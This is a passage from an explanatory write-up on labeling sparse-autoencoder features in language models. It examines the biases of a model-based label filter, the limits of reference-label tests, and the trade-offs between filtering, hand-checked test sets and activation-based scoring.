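2. The filter repeats the assessment more strictly on up to eight examples. Training requires two ratings of at least 4 and a label that fits 87.5% of the examples, or seven out of eight. Two of the three test sets require ratings of 5.

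Meng and colleagues do not report what share the filter discarded, but the training set sizes imply a range. For each dictionary, they set aside 2,200 pairs for testing and trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 of the rest, using the largest size available. A dictionary that supplied 12,000 training pairs must therefore have had between 14,200 and 26,200 usable pairs, or 5% to 10% of its features.

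| Training pairs used | Dictionaries | Share of features without a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 3 | 90% to 95% |
| 24,000 | 6 | 81% to 90% |
| 48,000 | 3 | At most 81% |

The dictionary inspected by hand is one of the three in the first row. The filter kept 5% to 10% of that dictionary's features, close to the 11.5% that people found usable, so its overall strictness seems about right. The researchers also inspected 50 of the pairs the filter kept and found them generally sound. But they don't describe checking the discarded pairs, so it's unclear how many good labels the filter removed.

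The filter probably favours certain kinds of feature. Its instructions focus on the most active token, and each example includes at most 18 tokens on either side, so features that depend on a longer context are likely to fail. Features that are easiest to describe by their effect on the output are also likely to fail. The pairs that passed were more common among low-numbered features, which this type of dictionary learns to prioritise. Because the filter is given only activating examples, it has no direct evidence that a label is too broad.

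These biases also affect the test, because its reference labels come from the same filter. The best version of the explainer matched 80.5% of the reference labels for low-numbered features, but only 56.1% for features drawn from the whole dictionary under the same strict standard. The Qwen model that filtered the labels also judges the answers, and its lenient instructions allow answers that are broader or narrower than the reference, so "animals" would pass for a feature about cats.

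The filter also removes nearly every example where the correct answer is that the feature has no clear pattern. The explainer is therefore trained on almost no examples of that answer, even though it would have been right for most of the 200 features inspected by hand.

### Three remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the labels with a model | Training data and reference answers | Errors the filter shares with the explainer; features it discards |
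| Check a small test set by hand | Reference answers | Errors in the training data |
| Score labels against activations instead of reference text | Testing, and training if the score serves as a reward | Whatever the chosen score does not measure |

Filtering is the only one of the three approaches that works on existing labels at the scale of a whole dictionary. It is useful for training, where losing some good labels matters less than learning from bad ones. It is less useful for producing reference answers, because the test then covers only features that are easy for the filter to judge.

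A hand-checked test set avoids that problem if it is a random sample that includes features without a clear pattern. The reference answers for DECODE took two minutes per feature, and at that rate 300 features would take ten hours. The reviewer should write each answer before seeing the published label or the explainer's output. Scoring against such a test set would have counted the right answer for the "rather than" feature as correct. It would also have revealed an explainer that repeats the mistakes in its training labels.

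People could check some of the training data. Meng and colleagues' explainer agreed with 41% of the strict reference labels from the whole dictionary when trained on only 1,500 filtered pairs, compared with 56% when trained on 48,000 pairs. Checking 1,500 pairs would take about 50 hours. Without a filter, a reviewer who found 11.5% of features usable would have to read about 13,000 to collect 1,500, which would take more than 400 hours. It therefore makes sense to filter first and have people check what is left.

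Scoring labels against activations requires no reference text, so a wrong reference label can't count against a right answer. In *SAEExplainer*, the first round of training with activation rewards raised the share of texts that strongly activated the feature by 26 percentage points. But the explainer learns to produce whatever kind of label scores well. When the researchers let it choose from more candidate labels per feature, that share rose further, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. They suggest that selecting for strong activation narrows a label's meaning.

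Two activation scores can also rank the same labels in opposite orders. For one feature, Pepper and colleagues compared a broad label about explanations of software and technology with a narrow one about the release history of Windows. The broad label scored 0.86 on detection and the narrow one scored 0, but none of the texts written from the broad label activated the feature, while all of those written from the narrow one did. The researchers chose this case because the disagreement was extreme, but it shows why a single score should not replace the reference labels.

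People can also take the scorer's place. *SAEExplainer* had three annotators read a label and two texts on similar subjects, then pick the one text that activated the feature. Over 50 features, they were right 43.7 times on average with the trained explainer's labels and 31 times with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would give 25. The correct answers came from recorded activity, so an error in a published label could not affect them. But the test was small and compared strong activity with none, so it provides little evidence of how well the labels describe weaker activity.
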